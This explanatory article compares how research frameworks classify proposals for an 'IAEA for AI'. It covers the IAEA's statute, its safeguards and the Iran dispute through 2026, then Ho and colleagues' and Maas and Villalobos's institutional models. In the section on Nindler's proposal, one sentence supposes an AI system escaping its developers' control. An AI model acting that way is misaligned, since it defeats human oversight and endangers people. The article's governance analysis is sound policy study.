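# "IAEA for AI": why classification frameworks label the same proposal differently

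## What the International Atomic Energy Agency does and cannot do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization in Vienna that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that they do not serve military purposes. Since 2023, politicians, company executives and scholars have called for an "IAEA for AI", a similar international body for artificial intelligence. Researchers have also published frameworks that sort international institutions, or proposals for them, into categories. Depending on the framework, an "IAEA for AI" is classed as a governance organization, an enforcement body, a monitoring and verification regime, or an agency that both promotes a technology and guards against its misuse. These bodies would be quite different. An enforcement body, for example, would need power over states that a monitoring regime would not. The classifications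 differ partly because the IAEA itself does several jobs, which it took on over some sixty years under several legal instruments.

### Five functions

The IAEA (1956) Statute, the agency's founding treaty, entered into force on 29 July 1957. Article II directs the agency to speed up and expand atomic energy's contribution to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that assistance it provides or supervises does not further any military purpose. The second duty covers only the agency's own assistance, and Article II does not give the agency the general task of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

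Article III lists what the agency may do and requires it to respect the sovereign rights of states. Membership itself requires little beyond paying a share of the budget and handing over scientific results from projects the agency has assisted. It does not oblige a state to accept inspectors in its nuclear plants. Most of the agency's binding force comes from further agreements that states sign individually.

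| Function | Legal basis | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion and technical cooperation | Statute, Articles III and XI | No state by default; a state that accepts a project must keep to its terms |
| Safety standards | Statute, Article III | The agency's own operations and those using its assistance; advisory elsewhere unless states ask for them or adopt them |
| Safeguards | Statute, Articles III and XII, plus separate agreements | States with an agreement in force, within its scope |
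| Emergency notification and assistance | Two conventions of 1986 | States that joined the conventions |
| Fuel supply | Statute, Articles III and IX | No state must contribute or buy; a buyer accepts conditions |

Promotion, the spreading of a technology and its benefits, begins with a member's request. A member that wants a research reactor, for example, can ask the agency for help finding material, equipment or finance. The agency may send experts to review the plan. The Board of Governors, the 35 member states that run the agency between its annual conferences, then considers the project's usefulness, funding and safety, the fair distribution of resources, and the needs of poorer regions. If the Board approves, the state signs an agreement promising that the help will serve no military purpose and that the project will come under safeguards, the agency's system of accounting, reports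 and inspections. Inspection therefore began as a condition of receiving help, which is why some people who want to copy this dual mandate for AI argue that states could be persuaded to accept oversight in return for shared benefits. Much of the agency's technical cooperation today has little to do with reactors and includes training radiotherapy staff and breeding sterile insects for pest control.

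The safety standards cover radiation doses, reactor design, waste and similar matters. They bind the agency itself and any operation that uses materials, services or information it has supplied. They do not bind a government that builds a power station without the agency's help, though many governments write them into national law.

The IAEA's emergency work has a separate origin in two conventions that governments negotiated within five months of the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. One requires its parties to promptly report a nuclear accident if the radioactive release could cross a border and affect safety in another state. They can send the report through the IAEA, which passes it on. The other convention lets a state ask for help in an emergency. A party that receives a request must decide quickly whether it can help, but it may refuse.

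The agency's 1956 statute gave it a much larger role in supplying nuclear fuel than it has since played. Under Article IX, members may place uranium and plutonium at the agency's disposal, and the agency may store them in its own depots, spread around the world so that no one region holds too much. A member that has offered material must deliver it to another member when the agency asks. The drafters had in mind something like a central bank for nuclear material, but supplier states mostly preferred to deal with their customers directly. Today the agency has a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which received its first delivery in 2019. A member state that loses its commercial supply can buy uranium for reactor fuel from the reserve if it meets the agency's conditions, including a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

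### How safeguards outgrew the Statute

In 1957 the agency could apply safeguards only to its own projects and wherever a state or group of states asked. It had no general procedures until 1961, when the Board approved the first safeguards document. That document covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, and later revisions extended it to larger reactors and other plants. Agreements of this early type apply to particular facilities and materials. Energy Jobline (2025), reprinting the agency's results for 2024, lists India, Israel and Pakistan as the states where inspectors still work under them.

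The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, expanded the IAEA's safeguards work. The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires them to conclude an agreement with the IAEA, known as a comprehensive safeguards agreement, that covers all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. For these states, safeguards became a standing obligation rather than a condition of receiving particular assistance. That obligation comes from a treaty that the IAEA did not write and is not a party to.

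Comprehensive agreements relied on checks of declared material, which could not reliably find material that a government had never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had secretly pursued nuclear weapons, with some of the work close to buildings they had been visiting regularly. In 1997 the Board responded with the model Additional Protocol. A state with a protocol in force must report on far more of its nuclear industry and let inspectors visit more locations at short notice, where they may swab surfaces for traces of uranium. Signing is voluntary. At 30 June 2025, by the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had an additional protocol.

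The agency's conclusions vary by state. Its findings for 2024, tabulated by the Japanese research agency JAEA, cover 190 states. For 75 of them, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which is its strongest finding. For another 92, it could conclude this only about the material that governments had declared. The five nuclear-weapon states and the three states under item-by-item safeguards received narrower findings about selected facilities or materials. The agency drew no conclusion for the remaining 15 because they still held an old version of the small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspection rules for countries with very little nuclear material. According to the IAEA, its Board decided in 2005 that the old version was a weakness in the system. The Board could stop accepting new protocols of this kind, but it could not rewrite existing ones without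 each state's agreement.

A proposal to copy the IAEA could refer to at least two versions of the agency. The 1957 version was a supplier and broker of nuclear goods, and its inspectors tracked the goods it provided. Today's agency is known mainly as an inspectorate, and most of the promises it checks come from the NPT. Copying the present Statute without something like the NPT would produce a body closer to the 1957 version, with broad powers but little to inspect.

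### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring, verification and enforcement are different activities, though writers often use the words interchangeably. Monitoring means collecting information about what states or companies do, for example with a camera in a uranium store. Verification means judging from that information whether a commitment is being kept, as inspectors do when they compare the camera's pictures with the state's accounts and conclude that nothing is missing. Enforcement means imposing penalties or restrictions on a party that breaks a commitment, as other governments do if they cut off trade because uranium is missing.

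Articles II, III and XII of the Statute describe monitoring and enforcement without using either word. Under Article XII, the agency may monitor by requiring operating records and calling for progress reports. It may verify by sending inspectors to account for nuclear material and "to determine whether there is compliance". For agency projects, inspectors have access on paper "at all times to all places and data" that they need. Under the NPT's comprehensive agreements, routine inspections are more limited, and inspectors mostly visit agreed points in declared facilities.

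The agency has some penalties of its own. If inspectors report non-compliance, the Director General passes the report to the Board, which calls on the state to correct the problem. If the state fails to do so in a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance and ask for supplied materials back. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, may suspend a persistent violator's membership privileges by a two-thirds majority. These penalties don't hurt a country that depends little on the agency's help. The IAEA cannot fine a state, embargo its trade, seize material or force its way into a site. Pressure of that kind has to come from outside the agency. Under Article XII, the Board "shall report the non-compliance" to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, as well as to every member state.

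### The Iran case, 2002 to 2026

Iran has been through this procedure twice, with very different results. It joined the NPT in 1970 and has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had not declared, and inspectors spent the next three years comparing Iran's revised declarations with what they found. In September 2005 the IAEA Board found in a resolution that Iran's "many failures and breaches" amounted to non-compliance under Article XII, and in February 2006 it reported Iran to the Security Council.

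News reports usually call this step a "referral". Security Council Report (2006), a research organization that follows the Council, noted that the Statute does not use this term and only allows the agency to "report" a problem or "notify" the Council of it. The Council does not have to wait for a report or notification, because the UN Charter lets it take up any threat to peace on its own initiative. The agency's report serves as evidence and a political signal, but the Council's fifteen members, five of whom hold a veto, decide what to do about the problem.

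In 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and to cooperate with inspectors. When Iran refused, the Council adopted a series of sanctions resolutions, beginning that December, and set up a committee to oversee them. The sanctions rested on Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers measures short of armed force, and every member state had to enforce them through its own laws, customs officers and banks. In 2015, after Iran agreed to limits on its nuclear program and closer monitoring in exchange for relief, the Council used the same article to lift the sanctions. That resolution, reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), ends seven earlier resolutions on Iran once the IAEA has delivered a specified report. The agency supplied findings at each stage, while governments applied the pressure and negotiated the terms.

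The second dispute with Iran began in 2019 and 2020, when inspectors visited three undeclared sites at short notice under the Additional Protocol, which Iran was then applying provisionally. In an IAEA statement of June 2025, Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at all three sites and that Iran had not satisfactorily explained them despite years of requests. The United States had left the nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the following year. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes that Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day. The United States joined the bombing, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency.

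UN sanctions came back that September through a process that bypassed the Board. Under the 2015 resolution's "snapback" clause, if a participant in the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. No permanent member could therefore veto their return. France, Germany and Britain made that complaint in August. A last attempt to extend the relief failed by four votes to nine, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, and the UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force from 27 September 2025. Russia and China hold that the clause never took effect. The dispute continued in June 2026, when the Council had to vote on whether it could meet to discuss the sanctions committee, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned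 Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. The meeting went ahead by 11 votes to 2.

The Board had still not reported its finding of June 2025. The UK government (2026) called the report a "mandatory obligation" under the Statute, but acknowledged that the Board had repeatedly put it off to give Iran time to change course. Article XII says the Board "shall" report non-compliance but sets no deadline. Almost fifteen months of diplomacy and, from 28 February 2026, a second war passed before the Board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions; Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the non-compliance concerned the old uranium traces, and the dispute over access to bombed sites was an additional issue.

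This time the report led to no Council action. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged action unlikely from the outset, since Russia and China had joined Iran in a statement that the decision lacked a legal basis. The day after the Board's vote, the two states again rejected the authority of the sanctions committee. Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) described this as effectively blocking the committee's work. A week later they vetoed an extension for the panel of experts that supports the sanctions, despite eleven votes in favor (Euronews, *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions*, 2026). In the General Assembly debate, China blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the deal and on the strikes (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh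 latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). When Grossi addressed the Council on 27 October, he could do little more than ask Iran for access and remind it of its legal obligation. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) called the Board's step largely symbolic.

Verification has broken down as well. In the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only one site in Iran, the undamaged Bushehr power plant. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has let no one into the bombed facilities since June 2025 and has not said what became of its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of this stock, meaning it no longer has the unbroken record that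 lets inspectors say where material is without counting it again. Iran's ambassador to the agency had argued in September that the strikes made safe access physically impossible. According to the four governments, Grossi believes no technical obstacle remains. Iran has also told the agency that talks on monitoring cannot continue under military threat, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026).

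The IAEA's Board reported to the UN Security Council under the same article of its Statute in 2006 and in 2026. The first report led to sanctions within a year because the Council's permanent members agreed, and the second has so far led to none because they do not. Judging by 2006, someone could reasonably see the IAEA as the first stage of an enforcement system. The events of 2026 suggest an inspectorate that depends on a country's consent and can do very little once the country withdraws it.

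### Sorting institutions by function

The frameworks discussed here mostly group institutions by function, meaning the kind of work they do. Grouping by subject would put the IAEA with other nuclear bodies, while grouping by function may put it with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants. Function is the obvious choice for people designing AI institutions, because every candidate would have the same subject and because grouping by function lets them borrow from any field where someone has already solved a similar problem.

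The method is easy to apply to an institution with one function. The IAEA has several, so whoever classifies it must choose a main function, list it under more than one, or create a mixed category. Choosing a main function is hard because Article II puts promotion first, but safeguards carry the strongest obligations and get nearly all the press coverage. The classification also depends on which bodies are counted as part of the institution. Enforcement is a marginal part of the agency's own work, but it becomes the last stage of the procedure if the Security Council and the governments that carry out its sanctions are included, at least in years when the Council can agree.

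A proposal for an "IAEA for AI" is even harder to classify than the IAEA itself, because it has no statute or track record to examine. Often it is only a sentence or two in a speech or article, and the reader has to guess which parts of the IAEA the speaker or writer had in mind. This ambiguity is separate from critics' common objection that software is nothing like uranium. A critic and a supporter can disagree about the merits of an "IAEA for AI" while picturing different agencies.

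## Classified as a governance organization: Ho and co-authors, 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the work that AI might require and then looks for precedents, which avoids guessing which parts of the IAEA a speaker had in mind. Seven of its eleven authors were academics, and the other four worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such institutions might oversee. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a post on Google DeepMind's website, Ho (2023) wrote that analogies with the IAEA and similar bodies "can be a useful start" but that AI will be unlike nuclear technology, aviation or particle physics. In a summary also titled *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho (2023) mentioned the UN Secretary-General's idea of an IAEA-inspired organization as part of a debate to which the paper could bring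 "conceptual clarity".

### Eight functions and four institutions

Ho and colleagues ask which benefits and risks of AI may be beyond what countries can handle alone, what functions (kinds of work) would help, and which institutions could perform them. Of the eight functions they list, four concern science and the spread of technology: researching AI safety, building expert consensus, developing frontier AI (the most capable systems), and giving countries access to it. The other four come under the heading "International Rulemaking and Enforcement": setting safety standards, helping governments implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power, data and models.

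They then match these functions to four objectives. Governments may want to spread useful technology, to harmonize their regulations, to ensure that AI is safe, or to manage geopolitical risks, such as the danger that rivalry will discourage states from regulating at all. The paper's main table records whether each function would serve each objective. These are its entries for the six functions that most concern the IAEA:

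| Function | Spreading beneficial technology | Harmonizing regulation | Ensuring safe development and use | Managing geopolitical risk factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop frontier AI | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Distribute and enable access to AI | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Set safety norms and standards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Support implementation of standards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
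| Monitor compliance | No | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Control inputs | No | No | Maybe | Yes |

The entries show what would be useful. The "Yes" for monitoring in the last column means that monitoring would help to manage rivalry between states, but not necessarily that any of the paper's institutions would do it.

The authors group the functions into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing power, like the particle physics laboratory CERN. A Frontier AI Collaborative, probably a partnership between governments and companies, would acquire or develop AI systems and give countries access to them. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.

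### The IAEA as a precedent for two models

In a footnote, Ho and colleagues cite three precedents for the Governance Organization: the IAEA; the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets standards for air travel; and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. For the Collaborative, they cite the IAEA's fuel bank, which is a uranium reserve in Kazakhstan, two global health partnerships, and the Atomic Development Authority. American officials proposed the Authority after the Second World War as an international owner of dangerous nuclear facilities, but it was never created.

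An "IAEA for AI" could therefore fit more than one category in this framework. A politician who cited the IAEA to propose an agency that shares AI with poorer countries would be describing the Collaborative, while one who cited it to propose common safety rules would be describing the Governance Organization. Ho and co-authors do not discuss this split, and they had little reason to, since they were sorting functions and mentioned the IAEA only as an illustration.

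They come closer to classifying actual proposals in a footnote to the section on the Governance Organization. The footnote lists five "discussions and proposals of an institution of this type", including a blog post by three leaders of OpenAI and remarks by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. Both used the IAEA as a model. In this limited sense, the paper labels an "IAEA for AI" a governance organization.

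The fuel bank is an odd precedent for the Collaborative. It's a backup for countries that already run reactors, while the Collaborative would serve societies that lack the technology, training or infrastructure to benefit from AI. The IAEA's technical cooperation is a much closer precedent. The safeguards condition on the fuel fits better than the bank's purpose does, because Ho and colleagues suggest that access to the Collaborative's technology could reward countries for joining a governance regime, or that the Collaborative could require them to join one first.

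Together, the Collaborative and the Governance Organization would thus recreate the old IAEA bargain of help in return for oversight. Ho and co-authors accept that one institution could take on several of their models, but their examples are a Commission that also does safety research and a Collaborative that grows into a Safety Project. They do not suggest merging the Collaborative with the Governance Organization, although the IAEA already combines roughly those two roles. None of the eight functions covers the IAEA's emergency work.

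### How much inspection the model includes

The IAEA is best known for its inspectors, but inspection is the least certain part of the Governance Organization. The abstract says the body "possibly monitors compliance with a future governance regime". The section on the model uses the word "perhaps", and the executive summary says the organization "may" do this work, alone or with industry groups. The paper describes standard setting and help with implementation without such qualifications.

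Ho and colleagues describe monitoring that ranges from mild to intrusive. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. More intrusively, an international body could check whether governments have adopted good regulations and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. Their examples of such bodies are ICAO, FATF and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping. At the intrusive end, inspectors would find and visit large data centers, an approach they call "partly analogous to IAEA safeguards". They attribute the idea to "some observers" and warn that agreement becomes harder to reach as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

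The IAEA appears in the section on the Governance Organization only in that parenthesis about safeguards. Ho and co-authors name FATF, ICAO and the International Telecommunication Union as examples of bodies that set standards and support their implementation, though the IAEA's safety standards would have qualified it too. The detailed discussion uses the IAEA only to illustrate an option that the organization might never take up, even though the footnote lists it beside ICAO and FATF, which suggests a model built around all three.

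"Partly" is a fair description of the analogy. A large data center, like an enrichment plant, is expensive and hard to hide, and the authors note that only a few countries host most of the cloud computing industry and its chip supply chain. But while nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a state's accounts, counting the chips in a data center wouldn't show what they had computed. The paper mentions automated monitoring as a possible way to examine large training runs without exposing secrets, but doesn't explain how it would work.

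Ho and colleagues discuss the closest equivalent to NPT safeguards under "the more distant case" of high-stakes agreements between states, such as arms control treaties. States might refuse to join for fear that others would cheat or that inspectors would reveal their secrets to adversaries. States would also have to negotiate verification, and Ho and colleagues note that such talks are always difficult and often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention. The word "future" in the abstract matters because, as with the IAEA before the NPT, inspectors would have little to do until states had made promises for them to check.

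Ho and colleagues use "monitor compliance" for audits, evaluations, certificates and licenses, so the function includes verification as well as collecting information. Enforcement appears in the title of the rulemaking group, but none of the group's four functions is to impose penalties, although withholding a license would come close. The paper discusses pressure mainly under incentives for participation. Governments might apply it by refusing to import AI from countries that the organization had not certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from countries without ICAO certification.

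### Whether it would control inputs

The model appears as an "Advanced AI Governance Agency" in the paper's table and as an "Advanced AI Governance Organization" in its text. These are almost certainly the same body, because the challenges in the table (persuading states to take part, keeping up with changing risks, and setting the right scope) match those in the section on the Organization. The authors don't explain the two names, and "Agency" probably doesn't signal a closer likeness to the IAEA.

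The difference over inputs matters more in practice. The Agency is the only possible institution that the table lists under rulemaking and enforcement, a group that includes controlling inputs. The section on the Organization covers only standards, implementation support and perhaps monitoring. A reader relying on the table's grouping could conclude that the body would have authority over advanced chips, but the text gives it none. The text is the better guide because it describes the institution in detail, while the table is a summary. The table also shows that national governments were already controlling inputs in 2023, through export controls on semiconductors.

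Control of inputs would bring the organization closer to the IAEA as its founders planned it. But the paper defines this function broadly enough to include anything that would "manage or monitor" computing power, so a register of chips would count as well as a power to withhold them. IAEA safeguards would count too, because they track nuclear material, the main input to a bomb. By this definition, inspecting data centers could be a way of both monitoring compliance and controlling inputs, so the text would let the organization carry out inspections under one function that it omits under the other.

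Belfield (2024) divides this work more clearly in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency (the "IAEA for AI") to harmonize and monitor national regulation, and a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement (the "NPT for AI"), through which states would restrict advanced chips. This "IAEA for AI" has a role close to that of the Governance Organization.

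### What ICAO, FATF and the IAEA have in common

The grouping works at a general level, because all three precedents set international standards and examine what states do. But ICAO and FATF publish standards and then check whether governments meet them, largely by looking at national laws and regulators. The IAEA keeps these activities separate, and its safeguards inspectors do not check whether a state meets the agency's safety standards. The inspectors also go into nuclear plants.

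The consequences of a bad finding also differ. If a country fails ICAO's standards, individual governments can bar its airlines from their airports. Many states that are not full FATF members follow its standards because they see doing so as in their own interest. The IAEA's main recourse is the Security Council, and the Iran case showed the limits of that recourse.

A month after the Ho paper, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) grouped institutions differently. Their paper, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, places ICAO with FATF and the IMO, and contrasts them with an institution modeled on the IAEA. Lewis Ho, Robert Trager and Allison Carnegie worked on both papers. The later paper proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave national regulators to deal with companies. The authors expect this to ease fears that international inspectors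 would spread the secrets of leading laboratories.

Participating states would enforce the rules through trade, by banning imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and might also deny those jurisdictions advanced chips. Trager and colleagues argue that if certification required states to have such bans in their laws, governments would need to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, whereas enforcement through the Security Council requires them to act together. The paper's comparison table marks the IAEA's enforcement role as ambiguous, since the agency only refers violations to the Council.

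The Ho table suggests the same boundary. Standards and implementation support get a "Yes" for harmonizing regulation and a "No" for managing geopolitical risk, while monitoring and input control get the reverse. The first two functions describe much of what ICAO does, and the other two are close to NPT safeguards. Safe development and use is the only purpose for which all four functions have a possible role. The Governance Organization therefore combines functions that, according to the paper's own analysis, often serve different purposes.

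The label "governance organization" doesn't distinguish a body that only sets standards from one that also inspects. A government that joined a standards body might have to send experts to meetings and revise some regulations. If the same body had inspectors, the government might have to open its most valuable data centers to foreigners. The word "governance" is little help, because the paper's abstract applies it to all the functions it lists, including access to AI. Maas and Villalobos's *International AI Institutions* (2023) later classified the same model under the coordination of policy and regulation, a narrower label that fits its core work better.

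### Idealized models

Ho and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They call the institutions "idealized models" and say that existing or new bodies could fill the roles. They also say the functions could "be split in multiple ways across institutions". In the conclusion, they say that their list of functions is incomplete and that they do not claim to have found the most promising grouping.

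This is a good defense of the paper as a guide to design. Someone planning an institution can take standards from one precedent and access from another without deciding what the IAEA "really" is. Microsoft's *Global Governance* studied several international institutions and similarly concluded that choosing the best analogy matters less than the range of functions AI requires.

The defense is weaker if someone uses the four models to classify proposals. A body that only sets standards and helps governments apply them gets the same label, Governance Organization, as one that also sends inspectors into data centers. An agency that verified an AI treaty but wrote no standards would be the closest copy of IAEA safeguards, yet it would lack the two functions the paper treats as the model's core.

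## Classified as an enforcement body: Maas and Villalobos, 2023

In their literature review, *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos discuss proposals for an "IAEA for AI" under Model 4, "enforcement of standards or restrictions". This model would clearly include an agency that verified an AI treaty but wrote no standards, even if the agency could not punish anyone.

Maas announced *International AI Institutions* on 27 September 2023, about two months after the Ho paper appeared. Ho and colleagues started from the work that AI might require, while Maas and Villalobos collected what other people had proposed. They reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and 35 institutions or agreements that writers often cited as examples, and added 24 examples that they thought writers had neglected. They mostly left out plans that relied on national law or existing bodies. They focused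 mainly on proposals for new institutions modeled on older ones, as an "IAEA for AI" would be.

### What Model 4 includes

Maas and Villalobos sort the proposals into seven models. By "model" they mean a cluster of similar institutions, and by "function" they mean the model's purpose or role, not a particular kind of work such as inspecting sites. The purpose of Model 4 is "to prevent the production, proliferation, or irresponsible deployment" of something dangerous or illegal. They list seven kinds of mechanism that serve it:

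- bans and moratoria
- nonproliferation regimes, which try to keep a technology from spreading to more countries
- export-control lists
- monitoring and verification
- licensing
- registers that track key resources, materials or stocks
- confidence-building measures, which make states' behavior more transparent to one another

None of these is a penalty for breaking a commitment, although a regulator can withdraw a license and a government can refuse an export. Monitoring and verification count as enforcement here only because they help prevent something.

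This broad category includes very different proposals. At one extreme, Turchin and colleagues wanted a UN-backed agency they called "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI". Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed a global watchdog with legal authority to halt unlawful attempts at artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Balwit discussed a much more modest measure, a registry of advanced chips. The section on Model 4 also covers codes of conduct for military AI that would have no institution behind them.

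### Where the IAEA appears in the review

Maas and Villalobos call the IAEA the most prominent example of Model 4, especially in discussions of institutions that could monitor and verify. They mean "in particular, its Department of Safeguards", which employs the nuclear inspectors. The review mentions several of the agency's other activities elsewhere.

| Model | What represents the IAEA | How the review presents it |
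|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific consensus-building | Nothing | |
| 2. Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Nothing | |
| 3. Coordination of policy and regulation | The agency as a whole | Common example |
| 4. Enforcement of standards or restrictions | The agency, in particular its Department of Safeguards | Most prominent example |
| 5. Stabilization and emergency response | The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | Underexplored example |
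| 6. International joint research | Nothing | |
| 7. Distribution of benefits and access | The fuel bank, and a network for sharing nuclear safety knowledge | Common example, and a precedent for one proposal |

Maas and Villalobos list the IAEA in Model 3 with the regulators of aviation, shipping and money laundering, much as the Ho paper did. They do not say which part of the agency they mean there. Its safety standards are the most likely, since the model covers institutions that align national policies or help governments carry them out.

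Model 5 lists the 1986 convention as an example that nobody had yet invoked for AI. This suggests that people who asked for an "IAEA for AI" before late 2023 were seldom thinking of the agency's emergency work, although it would be easier to adapt to AI than most of the agency's other work. A duty to warn other countries about a dangerous AI incident wouldn't require anyone to count chips or inspect data centers.

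In Model 7, the fuel bank is an example of conditional distribution, in which a country gets something useful if it accepts certain terms. The model also includes a proposal by Stafford and Trager that draws on the NPT. They argue that when one country is far ahead in AI, both it and its rivals can gain from a bargain in which the leader shares some technology and the others stop racing because they had little hope of winning. They call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect". An institution would have to manage the sharing, and they compare this institution to the IAEA's Global Nuclear Safety and Security Network, through which countries with mature nuclear programs pass knowledge to newcomers.

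The NPT is therefore also classified in two ways, as a precedent for stopping the spread of dangerous AI in Model 4 and as a precedent for sharing AI in Model 7. Both descriptions are accurate because the treaty asked most states to give up nuclear weapons and promised them help with peaceful nuclear energy.

The criticisms of Model 4 include Stewart's objection to the IAEA comparison, which is that safeguards would not work on AI systems. Stewart recommends a different IAEA service as a model, the advisory missions that review how well a country protects its nuclear material and facilities. In the introduction, Maas and Villalobos also ask whether AI might need a "hybrid" institution with a dual mandate like the IAEA's. Their discussion of the agency therefore doesn't fit neatly under the label "enforcement."

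### Proposals that appear under two models

Maas and Villalobos also sometimes place one proposal in more than one model. They put the Advanced AI Governance Organization, which Ho and colleagues proposed, in Model 3 for its work on standards and in Model 4 because it could monitor compliance through self-reporting or inspection.

The second entry, under enforcement, depends on monitoring, which Ho and colleagues described only as a possibility. The entry would have no justification if states decided against monitoring. It would stand if they chose self-reporting, the mildest option, and a body that collected governments' reports about themselves would then count as an enforcement institution.

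The Elders, a group of former world leaders, proposed an International AI Safety Agency patterned on the NPT and the IAEA. It is in Model 4 because it would keep powerful AI within safety protocols. They also wanted an IAEA-like institution to share AI's benefits with poorer countries, and that proposal is in Model 7. The two entries correspond to the two halves of the IAEA's mandate, so their proposal, which resembled the whole agency, ended up in both models.

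Other proposals with several functions appear only once. Chesterman's International Artificial Intelligence Agency, also modelled on the IAEA, would draw up safety standards, like the bodies in Model 3, and give early notice of emergencies, like those in Model 5, but Maas and Villalobos discuss it only under Model 4. They may have given second entries to proposals that described two separate jobs at some length, but they give no rule for when a proposal should have more than one.

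A strength of the review is that Maas and Villalobos classify proposals by what the agency would do rather than by its name. They put Marcus and Reuel's International Agency for AI in Model 2, political consensus-building, because it would bring experts together and develop tools. Guest's International Agency for Artificial Intelligence has nearly the same name, but they put it in Model 4 because it would carry out extensive verification, with on-site inspectors and mechanisms built into chips.

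Vague proposals made the sorting harder. Maas and Villalobos write in their conclusion that most proposals "are vague and do not develop the specific attributes" that an institution would need. They also recommend research on hybrids. An "integrated regulator" would combine policy coordination with monitoring and verification, which is roughly the Ho organization with inspectors. A "centralized control" institution would combine nonproliferation and export controls with control over access, and perhaps with verification. Of the hybrids they list, this one is closest to the IAEA and the NPT combined. In both descriptions, monitoring and verification are a separate part that a designer could add or leave out, whereas Model 4 includes them in enforcement.

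### Nindler's International Enforcement Agency

Nindler made one of the earlier proposals in Model 4, in 2019. As Maas and Villalobos describe it, an international treaty would set rules for safe AI research and development, and an International Enforcement Agency would support and implement them, drafting safety protocols and other measures. Nindler cites as precedents the IAEA, with its inspections, and the commission that is preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty and runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect tests. In extreme cases, force could back the agency's work under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which gives the Security Council its powers over threats to peace.

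The agency's general mission is "to accelerate and enlarge the contribution of artificial intelligence to peace, health and prosperity", although its name suggests a mission of stopping people from doing things. This is the promotional clause of the IAEA Statute with "artificial intelligence" in place of "atomic energy". The mission also includes the Statute's next clause, under which the agency must ensure that its assistance does not further any military purpose.

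Neither clause would give the agency power over a laboratory that never asked for its help. In Nindler's plan, the treaty on safe research would have to supply that power, much as the NPT did for the IAEA. This is therefore an enforcement proposal almost entirely because of the treaty rather than the borrowed mission.

The mission also fits the danger poorly. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) briefly summarizes Nindler's argument as mainly concerned with existential risks from superintelligent AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival from systems far more capable than people. A company could create such a system for peaceful reasons. A promise to avoid military uses covers much of the danger from a reactor, because the main fear is that someone will turn its fuel into a bomb. It would cover much less of the danger from an AI system that escaped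 its developers' control.

The work of Nindler's agency could fit several models. Drafting safety protocols resembles the standard setting in Model 3, inspections belong in Model 4, and spreading AI's contribution to health and prosperity might involve the sharing in Model 7. Maas and Villalobos chose only Model 4. That is sensible if the proposal can have only one label, since its purpose is to make states comply with a safety treaty. But the Security Council would control the plan's harshest measure, military force. Nindler's agency would depend on the agreement of the Council's permanent members, as the IAEA has over Iran.

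Hatz (2025) describes the proposal differently. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, Hatz cites Nindler among writers who use nuclear models for setting standards, monitoring compliance, implementing safeguards and helping with verification. That list does not include enforcement. Belfield dates the first proposals for an "IAEA for AI" to mid-2023, when the Pope, the UN Secretary-General and others took up the idea. Nindler had copied the IAEA's mission four years earlier, though Belfield's date may be right for the slogan.

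### Whether "enforcement" is the right word

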